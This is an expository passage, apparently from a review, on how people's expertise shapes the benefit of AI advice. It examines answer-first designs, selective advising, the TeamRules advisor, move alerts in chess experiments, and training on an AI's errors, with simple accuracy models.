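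Knowing about the step that the lists did cover had the opposite effect. In Kao (2023), companies that probably had their own data on the genes involved in a particular cancer responded to newly published links only about 40% as strongly as other companies did, presumably because they already knew much of what the lists contained.

Of the business, writing and legal experiments, the Kenyan one is the most likely to be a case where results depended mainly on choosing the right advice. A general adviser can suggest lower prices, more advertising or new products to almost any shop, but only some of these will suit a given shop. Bad choices can also explain why the weaker businesses lost money, which the two-step example can't, because a failed attempt in it does no extra harm.

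Suppose a good suggestion adds $100 to a shop's monthly profit and a bad one takes away $50. Given the same advice, an owner who picks a good suggestion 60% of the time gains $40 on average, while one who does so 20% of the time loses $20. An owner has to choose well more than a third of the time to profit from the advice. But the result alone does not show that the weaker owners chose worse, since they may have chosen well and lacked the money to follow through.

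The newest IT support staff also had trouble choosing which advice to use, and they solved fewer tickets when they had an AI tool, even though it was usually accurate. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, who gained almost nothing from GPT-4, may have had the same problem.

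## Fitting the advice to what the user knows

Designers have tried to keep the benefits of AI advice and reduce the harm by changing when an AI gives advice, how much of the answer it reveals, and what people know about its mistakes. The ideal measure would lower the misleading rate and leave the correction rate alone, but anything that makes people more cautious is likely to lower both. The formula for the net change in accuracy implies that this is worthwhile only if

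(fall in *m*) / (fall in *c*) > *a*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *a*)*p*)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4 for the invented novice and 0.7 for the invented expert. Lowering both rates by ten percentage points would reduce the novice's accuracy by 3 points and raise the expert's by half a point. Wrong advice misleads the novice more often, but the novice also has many more mistakes for the AI to correct, and so loses more from extra caution.

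Researchers have tested only some of these measures on people with different levels of knowledge or skill.

| Measure | Correction rate | Misleading rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person answers before seeing the advice | May fall | May fall | Lay people and doctors, on different tasks |
| The AI sometimes declines to advise | Rose among self-rated experts, no clear change among others | Not measured | Both groups, on the same tasks |
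| The advisor learns one expert's strengths | Rose where the expert was weak | Fewer chances to mislead in one case, more false alarms in another | Simulated experts only |
| The AI flags a decision but gives no answer | Depends on whether the person finds the answer | No wrong answer to adopt | Stronger and weaker chess players |
| The person learns about the AI's errors | May fall | Should fall | Doctors, with no untrained group for comparison |

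### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing. It gives them something to compare with the AI's answer and makes any disagreement obvious. This should lower the misleading rate most among people who could work out a good answer but would not otherwise have bothered. It does much less for people who can only guess. Answering first may also lower the correction rate, because people tend to stay close to an answer they have committed to.

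The evidence on forcing measures in general is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that in one-off decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but notes that studies often do not relate measures of reliance to users' expertise or task difficulty.

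Recent medical trials only modestly support having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In the 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who gave their own diagnoses first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first, but the AI could see their diagnoses and often repeated them. Designers can avoid this problem by hiding the person's answer from the AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on skin disease, doctors who received written reasons deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before giving their own, as one would expect if answering first protects people.

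A person's first answer also may not be their best effort. In the 2026 nephrology trial, doctors who expected AI advice gave weaker first answers.

Less skilled people may lose the most by sticking to their first answer. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tournament chess players evaluated positions from past games and could revise their evaluations after receiving outside advice. Good advice could have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players, but it did not, partly because weaker players lost more by keeping their own evaluations. Everyone evaluated the position before receiving advice, so the result does not show that committing to an answer made players stubborn.

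Answering first also takes time. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, which used this order, people who always received advice spent an average of 47 seconds in the last two tasks on their first answer and 48 seconds on the advice and their final answer. Answering first added less than 47 seconds, since they would have had to read the question anyway. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that forcing measures, though beneficial, often reduce usability and user satisfaction.

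The wording of a forcing measure can matter as much as its presence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants checked an AI's plans and drafts for errors. Those who received prompts about the plan's assumptions judged the work most accurately, followed by those who received no prompts, and then those who received what-if questions.

Giving advice only when someone asks for it is less intrusive and saves time, but it cannot correct mistakes that people do not suspect. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who rated themselves as worse at planning events asked an AI for help with the task more often. They gave these ratings at the end, so using the AI may have affected them. If self-ratings are a poor guide to skill, the people who most need a correction may not ask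 for one.

### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI does not always give advice in a 2026 experiment with 455 participants. For 213 of them, the AI gave advice on all eight tasks. The other 242 read that the AI would offer recommendations only when they would be highly valuable to them. On two of their middle four tasks, they saw only the message "No advice available." In the last two tasks, the AI advised both groups in the same way.

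The researchers actually chose at random which advice to withhold, and all the advice in the experiment was correct. So any effect on the last two tasks comes from having used a selective AI, not from receiving better advice.

Self-rated experts accepted more advice after using the selective AI, while other people seemed to accept slightly less. That decrease could easily be due to chance, but the two groups' responses differed statistically significantly (*p* = 0.016).

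| | Accepted advice, last two tasks | Right before → after advice, last two tasks | Right in the end, last six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, always advised | 38% | 65% → 78% | 83% |
| Self-rated experts, selective AI | 53% | 71% → 87% | 84% |
| Others, always advised | 73% | 61% → 90% | 92% |
| Others, selective AI | 68% | 60% → 85% | 84% |

The selective AI seems to have kept self-rated experts receptive to advice rather than making them more receptive. Before the AI had withheld any advice, those who answered wrongly accepted its correction about 60% of the time in both conditions. Later, they accepted it 67% of the time with the selective AI and 41% of the time with the one that always advised. These figures come from only 182 answers.

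Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that judging one recommendation after another tires people who already trust their own judgment. Self-rated experts rated the selective AI's burden 2.1 out of 5 instead of 2.6, while other people's ratings did not change. But in the researchers' own analysis, the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a rise of about 15. Participants also rated the burden after finishing all the tasks, so those who had accepted more advice may have remembered the AI as easier to use.

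#### Did acceptance improve accuracy?

Among self-rated experts, greater acceptance probably did improve accuracy in the last two tasks. Their final answers were right 87% of the time with the selective AI and 78% with constant advice, but six points of that nine-point gap were already there in their first answers. After adjusting for first answers, the researchers still found that the selective AI had a more favorable effect on accuracy for self-rated experts than for other people (*p* = 0.036), though they describe this result as exploratory.

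The advice that people missed in the middle four tasks almost cancels out this gain. Averaged over the last six tasks, self-rated experts were about equally accurate in both conditions. Other people were right 84% of the time with the selective AI and 92% with constant advice.

A real system would try to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, so it should perform better than one that withholds correct advice at random. But the experiment cannot show whether experts who become more receptive also accept more wrong advice. If they do, the misleading rate would rise along with the correction rate, and withholding advice would help only if the AI were accurate enough.

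### An advisor fitted to one expert

Instead of withholding advice at random, an AI can estimate when its advice would be useful to a particular person. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose a method called TeamRules for building such an advisor. It needs four inputs:

- past cases with known correct answers
- the expert's own decisions on these cases, with the expert's confidence in each
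- a record of when the expert accepted or rejected an AI's advice
- the cost of making the expert reconsider a decision, relative to the cost of an error

The method uses the record of accepted and rejected advice to train a model of how likely the expert is to change their mind, given their own confidence and the AI's. It then aims to minimize the total loss from wrong final decisions and from disagreements the expert has to resolve.

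For a yes-or-no question on which both kinds of error are equally bad, this objective leads to a simple rule. Let *k* be the probability that the AI is right when it disagrees with the expert, *s* the probability that the expert accepts its advice, and *α* the cost of a disagreement, with an error costing 1. If the AI stays silent, the expected cost is *k*, because the expert is wrong whenever the AI is right. If it speaks, the expected cost is

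*s*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *s*)*k* + *α*

Speaking is therefore better only when

*s*(2*k* − 1) > *α*

Suppose a disagreement is a tenth as bad as an error. If the AI is 80% likely to be right and the expert has a 30% chance of accepting its advice, the left-hand side is 0.18, so the AI should speak. If the expert is very confident and has only a 10% chance of accepting, the left-hand side falls to 0.06, and the AI should stay silent even though it is probably right. An AI that followed this rule would leave many of an overconfident expert's mistakes uncorrected unless it could find more convincing advice.

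TeamRules looks for such advice in the form of if-then rules, such as one that predicts heart disease when certain test results occur together. It starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything alone. It then repeatedly picks a case that adds to the total cost and tries adding, removing or replacing a rule. It keeps changes that lower the cost. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a change that raises the cost, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre set of rules. Once in use, the advisor gives advice only if a rule covers the case and the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

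#### Tests on simulated experts

The researchers tested TeamRules on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. They compared it with an ordinary advisor that used the same kind of rules but was designed only for accuracy and advised on every case. In one heart disease test, the simulated expert was right 83% of the time and the ordinary advisor 78%. The ordinary advisor made the expert's decisions worse even when there was no penalty for disagreements. TeamRules improved them or, when the penalty was high, mostly withheld advice.

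In a more detailed test, the expert diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, but was 97.5% confident about both. TeamRules directed 65% of its advice to cases involving women, although most patients were men. For women, the expert was nearly twice as likely to accept advice from TeamRules as from the ordinary advisor, because its advice was more accurate and more confident. TeamRules raised the correction rate for women, where the expert was weak, and gave the expert fewer chances to be misled about men.

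Another test treated missing the disease as three times as bad as a false alarm. TeamRules corrected 71% of the cases the expert had missed among younger patients, compared with 49% for the ordinary advisor. But it also led the expert to diagnose many more healthy patients with the disease, and total errors rose by 18%. The outcome was still better overall because the new errors were less serious than those it prevented.

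In that test, TeamRules was right in only 35% of its disagreements with the expert. A real doctor would probably start ignoring such an advisor, but the simulated expert kept responding in the same way. Its response also depended only on its own confidence, the AI's confidence and whether the AI was suggesting the disease or ruling it out, while real experts can sometimes tell that the advice itself looks wrong. These tests therefore show that the method can find useful advice for the kind of expert it assumes, but not that it would help real experts or novices.

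### An alert instead of an answer

An AI can also point out that a decision matters without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals. Thirty-six held official master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments but gave no move. In the rest, the players had no help.

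Both kinds of help led to better play than no help. Revealing the best move improved the immediate move most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Alerts improved the immediate move less but also led to better play afterwards.

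For expert players, alerts provided over 70% of the benefit of being shown the best move. Less experienced players benefited less from alerts and often needed more explicit help. This makes sense because an alert corrects a mistake only if players can find a better move themselves.

An alert gives people no wrong answer to adopt, so it could be a safer form of advice for experts when an AI is unreliable. The chess experiment did not test this, because its AI was extremely accurate. A less accurate AI could still do harm by raising false alarms, or by failing to alert people at an important moment, which would make them think nothing needs their attention. Some radiologists searched mammograms less thoroughly when an AI had missed the cancer.

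Even a correct recommendation may not suit a weaker player. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that the best move is usually defined by assuming perfect play afterwards. Suppose a sacrifice wins 95% of the time for a grandmaster but 30% for a beginner, who would win 60% of the time with a simpler move. An AI that recommends the sacrifice to both gives the beginner bad advice, even though the sacrifice is objectively stronger.

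Weak and strong players also need help at different moments. In a preliminary analysis, Narayanan and colleagues found that their method tended to help low-skill players when the opponent's king was exposed, but found no such tendency for high-skill players. This may be because strong players already know how to finish the attack. Similarly, an AI could cover different steps of a job for a junior lawyer than for a senior one.

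### Feedback and training on the AI's errors

Feedback on each decision could help people learn when the AI is unreliable and when they themselves are, which could lower the misleading rate and raise the correction rate. But people need to make some decisions themselves to learn from the results. The physicians who followed an AI's labels for an invented disease ended up with few untreated patients for comparison.

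*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. An AI alerted students to important positions, let them choose a move, and then either confirmed that it was the best one or showed them what they had missed. One group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. The loss was concentrated in problems difficult but within the students' reach, where the button let them skip useful practice. However, students with the button completed fewer training games, which may explain part of the difference. Both groups received feedback, so the experiment does not show how much the feedback helped.

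Training that shows people many of an AI's mistakes may make them warier of all its advice, which would lower both the correction rate and the misleading rate. Teaching them which kinds of cases cause the mistakes could lower the misleading rate with little effect on the correction rate.

Even this more useful lesson may help only people who can do the task themselves. Suppose an AI is right on 87.5% of ordinary cases but only half of unusual ones, which make up a fifth of the total, so it is right 80% of the time overall. Users learn to recognize the unusual cases, rely on their own judgment for those, and copy the AI on the rest. An expert who is right 85% of the time on both kinds would reach 87%, seven points more than by always copying the AI. A novice who is right half the time would stay at 80%, because they are no more accurate than the AI on the unusual cases. The novice would do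 better to pass those cases to someone else.

General courses about AI, like the one the physicians in Pakistan took, are not a direct test of such training. A doctor can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing that a particular program confuses vessel loops with aneurysms.

### Estimating what the user knows

An AI has to know something about its users before it can adapt to them, and learning this reliably takes a lot of data. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make errors independently. The person is wrong and the AI right in only 16% of cases, so it would take about 375 cases to get 60 chances for the AI to correct the person. If the person accepted half of those corrections, the estimate of their acceptance rate would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Separate estimates for different kinds of patients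 would require several times as many cases, all with known answers, and the estimates could become outdated as the person learned or the AI changed.

An advisor can be useful even if its estimates are imperfect. When researchers deliberately made TeamRules' predictions of the expert's responses less accurate, it added less value but still avoided most of the harm. They recommend testing each advisor on a separate set of cases before using it for real decisions, and not using it if it fails to help.

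Asking people how much they know is much quicker but may mainly measure their confidence. In the personal finance experiment, the self-rated experts' first answers were right 73% of the time across all eight tasks, compared with 70% for everyone else. Their average confidence in those answers was 73 out of 100, versus 52 for the others. Such self-ratings may be good enough to predict who would tolerate an AI that sometimes stays silent, but they are a poor way to decide who can do without its advice.

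This is much less difficult in chess because regular tournament players have ratings based on their results. Few professions have a comparable record of how well each person decides without help.
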